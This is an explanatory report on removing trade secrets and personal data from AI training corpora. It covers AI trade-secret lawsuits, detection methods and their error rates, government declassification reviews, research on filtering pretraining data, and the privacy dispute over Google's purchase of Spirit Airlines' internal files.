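The second version of the lawsuit focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. In June 2026 Lin dismissed it for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about the chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

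These rulings, as reported, depended on what OpenAI did. They don't settle whether any particular piece of xAI's information was a trade secret, so they give a company little help in deciding which sentences to scrub. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler says the February ruling reflects the basic principle that hiring from a competitor is different from stealing its secrets.

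Apple has had more success against OpenAI so far, but its case is about hardware. It sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI, the hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees had taken confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and that OpenAI offered not to use the information while the case continued. Apple has since said that OpenAI is under an order to stop using it.

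OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It claims that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, which lets Apple "accuse virtually any departing employee" of stealing secrets, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple replied that its lawsuit is about deliberate theft, not information that people kept by accident. OpenAI also accuses a worker who returned to Apple of taking documents about OpenAI's unreleased hardware. In October, OpenAI said the worker had taken more than 100 confidential files, while Apple said its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. The trial of Apple's claims is due to start in July 2027.

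### Why the wording can't settle the question

The research note and the legal tests support a general argument that nobody can define a protectable technique by the form of a text, meaning its words, numbers, format and length:

1. A detail is a protectable technique only if specialists don't generally know it, its secrecy gives it value and its owner has protected it.
2. Each of these conditions depends on facts outside the text, such as what other laboratories have published, what they plan to try and who has access to the note.
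3. Those facts can change while the text stays the same.
4. The same text can therefore contain a protectable technique in one situation and none in another.
5. A rule that looks only at the form of the text gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The imagined paper of 3 March is enough to establish the third premise. The first premise is easier to dispute, because a company doesn't have to use the legal definition. It could remove every numerical setting and every description of a training method, whether or not a court would protect them. A program could apply that rule fairly consistently, but the rule would also remove standard methods and published results, including much of what the company wanted its model to learn.

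The argument also applies to credentials, but secret scanners are still useful because many keys have a distinctive format that their issuer chose. Techniques have no issuer to give them such a format, and wrongly removing text from research notes does more harm than wrongly removing a suspected key.

An experienced researcher, or a model that has read the literature, might still judge the Heron note quite well by using outside knowledge. Form can also help to decide which documents to examine first, because a file full of training settings is more likely to contain a secret than the lunch menu.

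### Listing the secrets without defining them

The best reply is that a company doesn't need a general definition, because it knows its own business well enough to list its most important secrets and set the scrub to remove them. Governments do something similar when they list which facts about a subject are secret. Amodei's remark supports this approach. If a few small discoveries are worth $100 million each, a short list could cover a large share of the value.

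The trial judge's order in the Quintara case is a reasonable model for such a list, even though the judge had no authority to throw out the secrets that fell short of it. Besides the specific elements of each secret, the judge asked how it gained value from not being generally known and how the company had protected it. An entry for the Heron project might read:

> 7. Training problems are ordered from hardest to easiest, which prevents crashes late in long runs. Only the Heron team knows this. This entry should be reviewed if anyone publishes on problem order.

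With this entry, a reviewer decides whether a sentence reveals item 7, instead of whether it describes a technique. Two reviewers are much more likely to agree on the first question. The list also makes it easier to change a verdict. When a rival publishes a technique, the company can delete the entry for it and leave the text in the next training corpus.

However, the list has to be precise to be useful, and a precise list is the most damaging document a laboratory could leak. The list and any email that quotes it need to stay out of the training corpus. Anyone who uses the list to scrub the corpus, including an outside contractor, also learns every secret on it.

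The list will also be incomplete, because researchers asked for secrets are likely to remember their successes and leave out failed reward models and settings they no longer notice. If the company responds by listing everything that might matter, it ends up with broad categories again.

New discoveries are the hardest to cover. An engineer may write "giving it the hardest problems first" in a note on the day the crashes stop, weeks before anyone has repeated the experiment or understood its value. If the company collects its training corpus during those weeks, the list won't yet include item 7.

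## Whether reviewers or software can find protectable techniques in research text

Once the laboratory has listed its secrets, including the entry about putting the hardest problems first, someone still has to apply the list to millions of pages of notes, messages and code. The evidence on how well this might work comes from studies of related tasks, such as checking government files for nuclear secrets and filtering dangerous biology out of training data. None of these studies tested a detector on a laboratory's research techniques, so any recall figure for that task would be a guess.

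### Matching known strings and passages

Many companies already run data-loss-prevention software, which checks outgoing emails and uploads for confidential material. The same checks can run over a training corpus. Exact matching searches for strings on a list, which for the Heron note might be "Heron", "heron_final.yaml" and "2.4e-5". It would miss the learning rate if another engineer wrote it as 0.000024, and it would wrongly flag a document about an unrelated model that used 2.4e-5. Exact matching is no use for the data mixture, because "55 per cent" appears in all sorts of documents, or for the remark about the hardest problems, because people can phrase it in many ways.

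Fingerprinting can find longer passages, even if someone has edited part of the text:

1. Someone registers a confidential document.
2. The program splits it into overlapping runs of, say, five words.
3. It computes a hash (a short code) from each run and stores the codes.
4. It does the same for every document in the corpus and flags those that share enough codes with the registered one.

The sentence "Giving the model the hardest problems first stopped the late crashes" has 11 words and so seven five-word runs. If someone pastes it into an email, all seven match. If a colleague writes "Late crashes went away once it saw the hardest problems first", none match, because the two sentences share at most four words in a row. Using four-word runs would produce one match here, but also many false alarms from ordinary phrases.

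Fingerprints would therefore detect copies of the Heron note and its configuration file, even under another file name, but not a description of the same discovery in new words. Like pseudonyms computed from names, the fingerprints should depend on a secret key. Otherwise, a thief could find short secrets by trying every plausible value.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people label example passages according to whether they reveal a technique, and training adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels. The company then removes every passage that scores above a chosen threshold.

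A classifier would probably flag the learning rate, batch size, data mixture and perhaps the number of chips in the Heron note, because they resemble the settings in other sensitive passages. It might well miss the failed reward model and the hardest problems, which the engineer describes in everyday language. It would also have difficulty distinguishing the batch size, which is an ordinary choice, from the data mixture, which is a secret, because the difference depends on what other laboratories know.

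False alarms are a bigger problem in a real corpus than in most tests, because techniques are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million documents reveal one. A classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- techniques found = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- false alarms = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950
- precision = 950 / 50,900 ≈ 2 per cent

Checking every document the classifier flagged would take about 1,700 hours at two minutes each. The classifier would have 95 per cent precision on a test set in which half the documents were sensitive.

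### Language models with a written policy

A company can also give a language model the list of secrets along with each passage, and ask which entry the passage reveals, if any. Of these methods, only this one could recognise the hardest-problems discovery in almost any wording. The model could also find the data mixture and the failed reward model if they were on the list, without flagging Adam or the batch size. For the one-line sorting command, it would need enough surrounding code to identify what the program was sorting.

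A model given a list of secrets to find would miss any that nobody had listed. The company could ask it to flag unlisted techniques that seem new, but the model would then have to judge whether specialists already know them. Its training data may be months old, so it might flag a method that another laboratory published last week.

At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, having a model read a corpus as large as Google's trillion tokens once would cost $100,000. Using a model 30 times as expensive would cost $3 million. The company would have to pay again whenever a change to the list affected old documents.

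### Leaving out whole projects

The company could instead exclude Heron's folders, code and chat channels from the corpus. This would remove all ten details in the note without anyone having to recognise a technique, so it would protect a new discovery from the day an engineer wrote it down. It would also remove the advice to check the last batch of data, which could help every other team.

Exclusion fails when information leaves the project. The engineer sent the original message about the reward model to a colleague, possibly in a private conversation outside Heron's channels. The finance department may have a record of the 512 chips. An engineer who moves to another team may write "let's sort the problems the way we used to" in that team's notes.

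The methods work better together. A company could exclude its most secret projects, use fingerprints to find copies of their files elsewhere, and have a language model check the remaining text against the list. All three would still miss a casual remark, made outside those projects, about a discovery that nobody had listed.

### How a classification guide works

Governments have applied lists of secrets to large collections of documents for decades. In the United States, an official authorised to classify information writes a security classification guide for a programme. The guide records which facts are secret, why, and for how long, and staff apply it to every document they write. Under Defense Department security requirements reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), a guide must "identify specific items, elements, or categories of information to be protected".

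The Department of Defense's current instructions for writing security classification guides are in *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Under the department's 1999 handbook, the writer of a guide looked for existing guidance, determined the state of the art, and identified "advantage factors" before making the initial decisions about secrecy. These steps resemble the first two legal tests for a trade secret.

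A guide can treat closely related facts differently. An invented one for Heron might include these entries:

| Fact | Treatment in the corpus | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains models on mathematics problems | Keep | Not needed |
| The order of the problems affects crashes | Remove | If anyone publishes on problem order |
| The exact data mixture | Remove | When the next model replaces Heron |
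| The second reward model made things worse | Remove | When the laboratory publishes the result |

Even with such a guide, a reviewer has to notice when a passage reveals one of the facts indirectly.

### Two hundred million pages of nuclear files

The US Department of Energy's search for nuclear secrets in public files shows how people perform at this task at very large scale. In the late 1990s, Congress became concerned that other agencies had mistakenly released nuclear weapons information when declassifying old records. It told the department to re-examine files at the National Archives, some of which had been open to the public for years. Reviewers looked for "Restricted Data", which covers weapon design and the production of nuclear material, and "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still secret despite its name and covers military matters such as stockpiles and storage sites.

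*How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) reports that by August 2006 the department had surveyed 204 million pages and found 6,640 that should not have been public, or about one in 31,000. Of these, 2,314 contained Restricted Data and 4,326 contained Formerly Restricted Data.

This rate doesn't show how often the original reviewers missed a secret, because most of the 204 million pages probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The count also leaves out mistakes caught before release. Early in the programme, the Department of Energy reported that its staff had stopped the release of about 2,250 documents that other agencies had wrongly declassified, compared with the 2,766 it had found in the public files by 2006.

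The search had cost almost $22 million by then, or about $3,300 for each secret page found and 11 cents for each page overall. If a reviewer cost $50 an hour, 11 cents would pay for about eight seconds, so the department can't have read every page closely and may have missed some secrets itself.

Results varied greatly between batches. The table combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006), Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006), and the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

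| Batch | Pages examined | Secret pages found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | over 2.5 million | 9 | 1 in 280,000 |
| August 2006 report | over 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| May 2007 report | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

The rate in the worst of these batches was about 440 times the rate in the best, so a company that found almost no secrets in one department's files would have little reason to assume another department's were equally clean.

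The 2007 report also suggests why reviewers missed things. All 515 documents in that batch came from the State Department and the Army, and the people who declassified them probably knew less about nuclear weapons than Department of Energy reviewers did. The Department of Energy adds that training other agencies' reviewers was reducing the error rate. A contractor without AI expertise who reviewed an AI laboratory's notes would be at a similar disadvantage.

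Incorrect labels may also have contributed. Of the 515 documents, 307 had the wrong secrecy markings. These included all 40 documents in one group but only 20 of 137 in another, so reviewers made many mistakes even when the labels were right. A company that relied on its engineers to mark sensitive notes as confidential would probably have both incorrect labels and reviewer mistakes.

Only 13 per cent of the pages in the affected documents, 1,193 in all, contained nuclear secrets. Discarding the documents entirely would also have removed almost 8,000 pages that contained none.

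The documents dated from 1950 to 1966, but the department argued that the designs were still dangerous because a country building its first nuclear weapon would find early, simple ones easiest to use. Similarly, an AI technique that leading laboratories have abandoned could help a company several years behind them.

### Experts who removed public facts

Government reviewers have also withheld a great deal that didn't need protection. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees US government secrecy, published *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) on agencies' efforts since 1995 to remove declassified records from public view. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006), the auditors judged 24 per cent of the withdrawals they sampled clearly inappropriate and another 12 per cent questionable.

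History News Network reports that the sample contained 1,353 records and that in many cases the withdrawn material had already appeared elsewhere. If the auditors were right, the agencies' precision was between 64 and 76 per cent. The audit also measures how often experts disagree, but it covers only records that a reviewer had already decided to withdraw, so it doesn't show how many secrets the agencies failed to withdraw.

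Burr describes an extreme example in which Pentagon reviewers blacked out numbers that had been public for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, US defence secretaries published how many missiles the country had, including 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titan IIs and 656 missiles on submarines. Reviewers later removed these numbers from old documents, even from charts that a historian's report had copied from a public 1971 statement and marked as unclassified. Burr suggests that the reviewers didn't know where the charts came from. The Pentagon restored the numbers in the charts in September 2006 after an appeal.

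Someone who hadn't read the AI literature could easily do the same to the Heron note by removing a batch size that appears in dozens of published papers.

Written rules didn't make the decisions consistent either. In 1999 and again in 2006, the government released a 1964 memorandum by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, with very different passages blacked out each time. Burr found similar differences between two releases of Henry Kissinger's notes for a 1974 meeting. The differences came partly from a stricter policy, so they don't measure how often two reviewers would disagree under the same policy. But anyone with both copies of a document could read in one much of the text blacked out in the other.

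### Software that reviews government records

Freedom of information laws require governments to release documents on request, but let them withhold certain kinds of content. Researchers have tried to automate part of the review for such content. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a procedure in which a classifier labels a batch of documents, a person reads each document and records a judgement, and the process repeats with the next batch.

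Much of this research uses little data. *SARA* (2024) notes that a series of studies all used the same 3,801 government documents. Larooij and Graus (2026) report in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that those documents are not public. They tested language models on a different, public collection.

Larooij and Graus tested whether two language models could identify sentences covered by a US rule that lets agencies withhold internal advice and opinions that come before a decision. The models were Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a government's own computers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each classified 4,502 sentences from the files of two officials in the Clinton White House. People had labelled 1,291 of these sentences as falling under the rule.

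| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model trained on labelled sentences | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini, one-line question | 81% | 55% |
| Qwen, one-line question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and five difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen, same prompt plus checks by further copies of the model | 46% | 56% |

Gemini had the highest recall of the methods tested, but it would still miss about 250 of the 1,291 sentences and wrongly flag about 840 others. Qwen did almost as well once the prompt explained the rule in steps and included examples Qwen had previously got wrong. This is encouraging for companies that can't send their notes to an outside provider. Recall fell sharply when further copies of Qwen checked the answers, so more checking doesn't necessarily make a scrub safer.

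Research techniques are probably harder to detect than these opinions. The labels cover only sentences that fall under the rule in any context, but whether a technique is protectable depends heavily on context. The sentences the models flagged also tended to combine first-person words with verbs of opinion, as in "I think we should", and a remark about sorting problems by difficulty has no comparable wording. *Archives and AI* (2021) reports a similar objection from archivists, who argue that a document's subject alone can't determine whether it is sensitive.

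Larooij and Graus also report that earlier classifiers performed differently when the training documents came from a different official or reviewer. A classifier trained on the Heron team's notes might therefore do worse on another team's. However, they cite research showing that software makes human reviewers substantially faster and more accurate, so even an unreliable classifier may help decide what people should read first.

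### Removing a whole subject from training data

Filtering has worked better when the target is an entire field of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the relevant topics. After further checks, they had a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them.

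The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set. Its precision was 58 per cent on scientific papers and 44 per cent when the test also included ordinary web pages. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the real training data. A more selective version, which passed the documents the blocklist flagged to a trained classifier, removed only 0.9 per cent at one setting, so most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless.

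O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on questions about hazardous biology, excluding those that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a separate test without answer options, they checked whether the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than three wrong ones.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The table gives the results for O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter and the filter Anthropic chose.

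| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology with options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology without options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | not given |
| Chen and colleagues, hazardous weapons knowledge | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% |

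O'Brien and colleagues' filter reduced models' scores to chance on one test but not the other. They suspect models can use general strategies to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained further on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. This would matter if a company's model were stolen, because removing knowledge before training left much less for a thief to recover than teaching a finished model to suppress it.

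Anthropic's filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on documents that Claude had written for the test. They scored them with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers used the smaller model. When they also had Claude check the smaller model's results, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions.

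Chen and colleagues suggest that the real training documents differed from the invented ones in the test, and that a written policy may not convey subtle distinctions as well as labelled examples do. A company that plans to give a language model a list of secrets to look for therefore risks ending up with a detector that does very well on invented examples but fails on real notes.

### Hiding passages inside useful documents

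Both of these experiments removed whole documents, which wastes a lot of text if only one sentence is sensitive. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the more precise method of filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe substitute for dangerous subjects, from models while keeping knowledge of biology.

A classifier scored each token. The researchers didn't train the model to predict the medical tokens, which they either left visible or replaced with a marker. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

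The advantage of token filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it set back the model's medical learning much further than document filtering did. An ordinary model needed only about one 7,000th of the computing power to match the medical performance of the token-filtered model, compared with about one 30th for the document-filtered model.

This method suits research notes, where a company may want to hide the discovery about the hardest problems but keep the advice about checking the last batch of data. Replacing the sensitive words is safer than leaving them visible, because a model could still learn something from visible words as context. Neither approach helps if the classifier misses the words that reveal a technique.

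### Why a laboratory's own methods are harder to filter

Hazardous biology has specialised terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "reverse genetics", that rarely appear in other documents. Researchers could also use a public collection of 24,453 relevant papers and an existing set of test questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating these materials, along with similar ones for other subjects, had cost more than $200,000. They used the existing test as their target, so they did not have to decide exactly which knowledge is dangerous.

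A laboratory would have to produce its own examples and test questions. It might have only three sentences about the hardest problems, written in ordinary words, which is far too few to train a classifier. It could have a language model write more, but Chen and colleagues' results show how misleading invented examples can be. The examples and test questions would need the same protection as the list of secrets.

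A filter can make some errors and still keep a model from learning a field of knowledge. If 2 per cent of the papers on dangerous viruses remain in the corpus, the model has still lost most of what it would have needed to become an expert. A single sentence, however, can contain the entire Heron discovery. A model may not learn a sentence it sees only once, but colleagues are likely to mention a useful discovery many times.

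Removing too much also does more harm to a laboratory than it did to O'Brien and colleagues, who could discard 8 per cent of their web documents and train on others instead. A laboratory has no other supply of its own research notes, and most of the documents that look sensitive will come from the teams whose work it most wants the model to learn. Anthropic, describing an experimental method called GRAM for controlling access to a model's abilities, warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A laboratory's techniques are probably entangled with its engineers' general skill in the same way.

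Unlike people who filter the web, the laboratory knows who wrote each document, for which project and when, and it can ask the author. That information may be more useful than anything a classifier can find in the text.

### When the secret is what the model should learn

Even with a perfect detector, the laboratory would have to choose between removing its techniques and training a model on them. If the detector removed every detail in the Heron note that might be valuable to a rival, little would remain except the Adam optimizer, the batch size, a test score and the advice about the last batch of data. A general model would already have learned about Adam and ordinary batch sizes. Training on such notes would teach a model how the laboratory's researchers write without teaching it what they have discovered.

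How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Google's internal model helps engineers with build rules and code changes, so a similar company could exclude its most secret research projects from the training data without losing much. But a model that designs training runs needs information about which data mixtures worked and which reward models failed, and those are the details a competitor would want.

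A laboratory could avoid the conflict by keeping techniques out of the model's parameters and putting them in the prompt when an authorised person needs them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness in a public model that anyone can misuse, but they point out that a provider could use it to give only trusted users access to sensitive knowledge. A laboratory's software could retrieve the Heron note only for the Heron team, which would restore the access limits that are lost when a model is trained on the note.

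Supplying the information in the prompt works well for individual facts, such as the data mixture. It may work less well for the judgement that comes from seeing thousands of experiments, because nobody can fit them all into one prompt or always know which to retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues' test was also easy, because the passage they supplied always contained the answer.

The laboratory could also train a separate model on the unscrubbed notes and let only a few researchers use it. Those researchers would get the full benefit of the notes, and the laboratory wouldn't need to define or detect protectable techniques. But it would have to pay for another model and protect it especially well, since anyone who stole its parameters could extract techniques from every project.

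## Checking a scrub: how much is left, and cases from 2026

Every detector misses something, so before training, a company needs to know how much sensitive content remains. This is hard to measure, because a program that could find all of it could also have removed it. People can read only a small sample of a large corpus, and a sample with no sensitive content is much weaker evidence of a clean corpus than it seems. The issue became a public dispute in 2026, when Google agreed to buy the internal files of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines and former staff wanted to know who would check that their details had been removed.

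### Estimating the residue

If each sensitive document contains one sensitive item, then

items left = documents × share holding an item × (1 − recall)

Suppose a corpus has 600 million messages, one in 1,000 holds something sensitive, and the scrub has 99 per cent recall:

600,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 6,000

The scrub removes 594,000 items and leaves 6,000. The answer changes a great deal with either of the assumed rates.

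| Share of messages holding an item | Left at 90% recall | Left at 99% recall | Left at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |

The share of messages that contain sensitive details depends on what the company is looking for. Passwords may be rare, but most emails contain somebody's name. If 60 per cent of 600 million messages contain one name each, a detector with 99 per cent recall misses 3.6 million names.

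A company can avoid guessing the share if it knows how many real items the scrub removed:

items left = items removed × (1 − recall) / recall

If a scrub removed 594,000 items, it missed 6,000 at 99 per cent recall, but about 31,000 at 95 per cent. Companies that announce a scrub often give only the number of items removed, as Nuix did for Enron's emails. A large number could mean that the scrub was thorough or that the corpus contained a lot of sensitive material.

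### What a clean sample proves

The usual check is to have people read a random sample of scrubbed documents. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 documents and find nothing sensitive. If a share p of all documents still held something sensitive, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of documents are affected. In a corpus of 600 million, up to 600,000 documents could still be affected.

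If reviewers find no misses, dividing 3 by the number of documents read gives the approximate upper limit on the share still affected. Finding one miss in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, or 950,000 documents. Reviewers also overlook some misses. If they notice only 80 per cent, the limit for a sample in which they find none rises from 600,000 affected documents to 750,000.

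In the example above, 600,000 messages were sensitive before the scrub, so a clean sample of 3,000 is barely enough to show that the scrub did anything. To show that no more than 6,000 sensitive messages remain, reviewers would have to read 300,000 messages without finding a sensitive one, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each. If exactly 6,000 remained, the check would probably fail, because reviewers would expect to find three of them.

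Measuring recall directly takes just as much reading. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector catches at least 99 per cent of sensitive items, reviewers would need to find about 300 such items in the unscrubbed corpus and confirm that the detector caught them all. If one message in 1,000 is sensitive, that means reading about 300,000 messages. A company can also plant invented names and keys before the scrub and count how many remain afterwards, but this measures recall only for the kinds of detail that someone thought to plant.

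### Misses that cluster and checkers with the same blind spots

Detectors tend to miss the same thing repeatedly, so much of what a scrub misses may be in a few places, such as one department's scanned forms. In the Department of Energy's search for nuclear secrets, secret pages were also far more common in some batches than in others.

Clustered misses don't invalidate a sample if reviewers draw each document separately from the whole corpus. But it is often easier to choose some mailboxes and read part of each. Suppose reviewers read 100 messages in each of 30 mailboxes, and all the misses are in 1 per cent of mailboxes. The chance that they choose none of the affected mailboxes is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. Even after 3,000 messages, a clean result shows only that at most about 10 per cent of mailboxes are affected.

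Even a random sample may contain very few documents of the riskiest kind. The best remedy is to sample each department and file type separately, and to read more documents from those where a miss would do the most harm.

A different problem arises when the checker is another program. Companies can estimate the total number of sensitive items from how much two detectors' finds overlap, in the way that biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

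estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sensitive items and the scrubbing program finds 900. A second program also finds 90 per cent, and its errors are independent of the first program's, so it finds 810 of the same items and 90 of the 100 that the first one missed. The estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which is correct.

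Now suppose that 80 of the 100 missed items are usernames, which neither program detects. The second program finds the same 810 items but only 18 new ones, so the estimate is 900 × 828 / 810 = 920. The company concludes that its scrub missed 20 items when it missed 100. Two programs trained on similar data could easily share a weakness like this, and so could a reviewer who has the same written instructions as the scrubbing team. Running the original detector a second time is the worst check, because it has all the same weaknesses.

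### What Spirit put up for sale

Spirit Airlines stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. In August, Google won the auction of Spirit's internal data with a bid of $10 million. Google wants to use the data to improve its products and AI models. The data includes about 600 million emails and Teams messages, the number used in the example above. The table lists part of the August sale schedule, as reported in PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026).

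| Included in August | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts | 100 million |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million |
| Files on OneDrive and SharePoint | 37.7 million |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Lines of code, in 516 repositories | about 30 million |
| Employee records, going back to 1986 | 175,658 |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million |
| Employee tax forms | 148,018 |

Spirit kept its 97.5 million customer profiles out of the sale, along with recordings of customers' calls and its loyalty scheme.

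A banker working for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The schedule included tax forms and payroll records, so that could be true only if the scrub was perfect. Google also told Axios, "We will not receive any personal information from this dataset." No published test of a detector supports such a promise for hundreds of millions of informal messages.

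### Who chose and paid the scrubbing firm

Google described the scrubber as an independent third party. The August agreement gave Google a good deal of influence over that firm, as The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* explains:

- Spirit had to send the files to one or more firms "acceptable to or designated by Buyer".
- Google had to pay for the scrub on top of the $10 million.
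- Google could review the process and comment on it, and Spirit had to consider the comments in good faith.
- The firm had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction.

The Next Web calls this standard commercial drafting. Google also has reason to want a thorough scrub, because leaked personal details would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. But it is buying the data for its detail, and heavy editing would make the data less useful. The firm has a reason to please the client that picked it. Spirit has no customers or staff left to lose, so it has little reason to insist on a more thorough scrub.

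The scrubbing firm had to meet California's standard for de-identified data, whether or not Californian law applied, and the federal health privacy standard for medical information. It also had to preserve referential integrity, meaning the links between records. The Next Web points out that these links are much of what makes the archive valuable. A model can use them to follow a problem from a support ticket to the emails about it, the code change that fixed it and the effect on flights.

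Because of these links, one missed name can reveal who is behind a pseudonym throughout the archive. If an employee's name appears in 500 messages, a scrub that removes it from 99 per cent of them leaves it in five, any of which could reveal who the pseudonym refers to.

Google promised not to deliberately link the data to any person or household. It could share the data with others who made the same promise. PPC Land found no limit on how many times the data could be passed on and no duty to disclose who received it.

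### The objections

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected in August but did not try to stop the sale. According to *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), the union complained that the agreement's privacy terms were written for consumers, although most of the sensitive material was about employees. The union also objected to the links between records.

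EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, supported the union in a court brief on 1 October. Two of its lawyers set out the case in more detail in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026). They argue that messages could reveal health problems, religious beliefs or attempts to organise against management. Employees had no formal part in choosing or checking the scrubbing firm. Even if Google promised not to re-identify them, they could not enforce the promise because they were not parties to the contract.

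A week later, 121 members of Congress asked both companies to halt the deal. They wrote that removing direct identifiers doesn't necessarily make data anonymous, particularly now that AI can help identify people. If the sale went ahead, they wanted the companies to listen to former employees about the scrub, leave out as much employee data as possible, limit how Google could use the rest, and arrange an independent review (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). The experiments that identified people from anonymised interviews and forum posts support the lawmakers' main point, although nobody has published such a test on a company's linked email and chat.

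PPC Land reports a different objection from the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell. In two competition disputes, Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals by arguing, in Chapell's summary, that truly anonymising it is all but impossible. Google could reply that it has promised not to re-identify Spirit's staff, whereas it can't control what rivals do with search data. That reply relies on Google keeping its promise and doesn't show that emails are easier to anonymise than searches. Emails may well be harder, since they are longer and the same colleagues appear in them repeatedly.

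The court had also appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, who reported that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect customers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reports that she recommended approval but did not assess the risks to employees or other outsiders. Her recommendation therefore didn't cover the union's complaint.

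### The November terms

On 9 November the companies filed a revised agreement, and the union withdrew its objections. The main change was to leave whole categories of employee data out of the sale. The reported exclusions are:

- health and medical records
- results of drug and alcohol tests
- identification documents
- payroll information
- performance reviews, and safety and disciplinary records
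- grievance and arbitration filings

This list combines accounts from *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) and *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), the latter of which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

Leaving out a payroll database reliably removes its contents, but employees also discuss their pay and health by email. If a flight attendant told a supervisor on Teams about a hospital appointment, leaving out the medical files would not remove that message, and only the scrub could. Google still gets most of what it originally wanted, including the emails, the Teams messages and the code.

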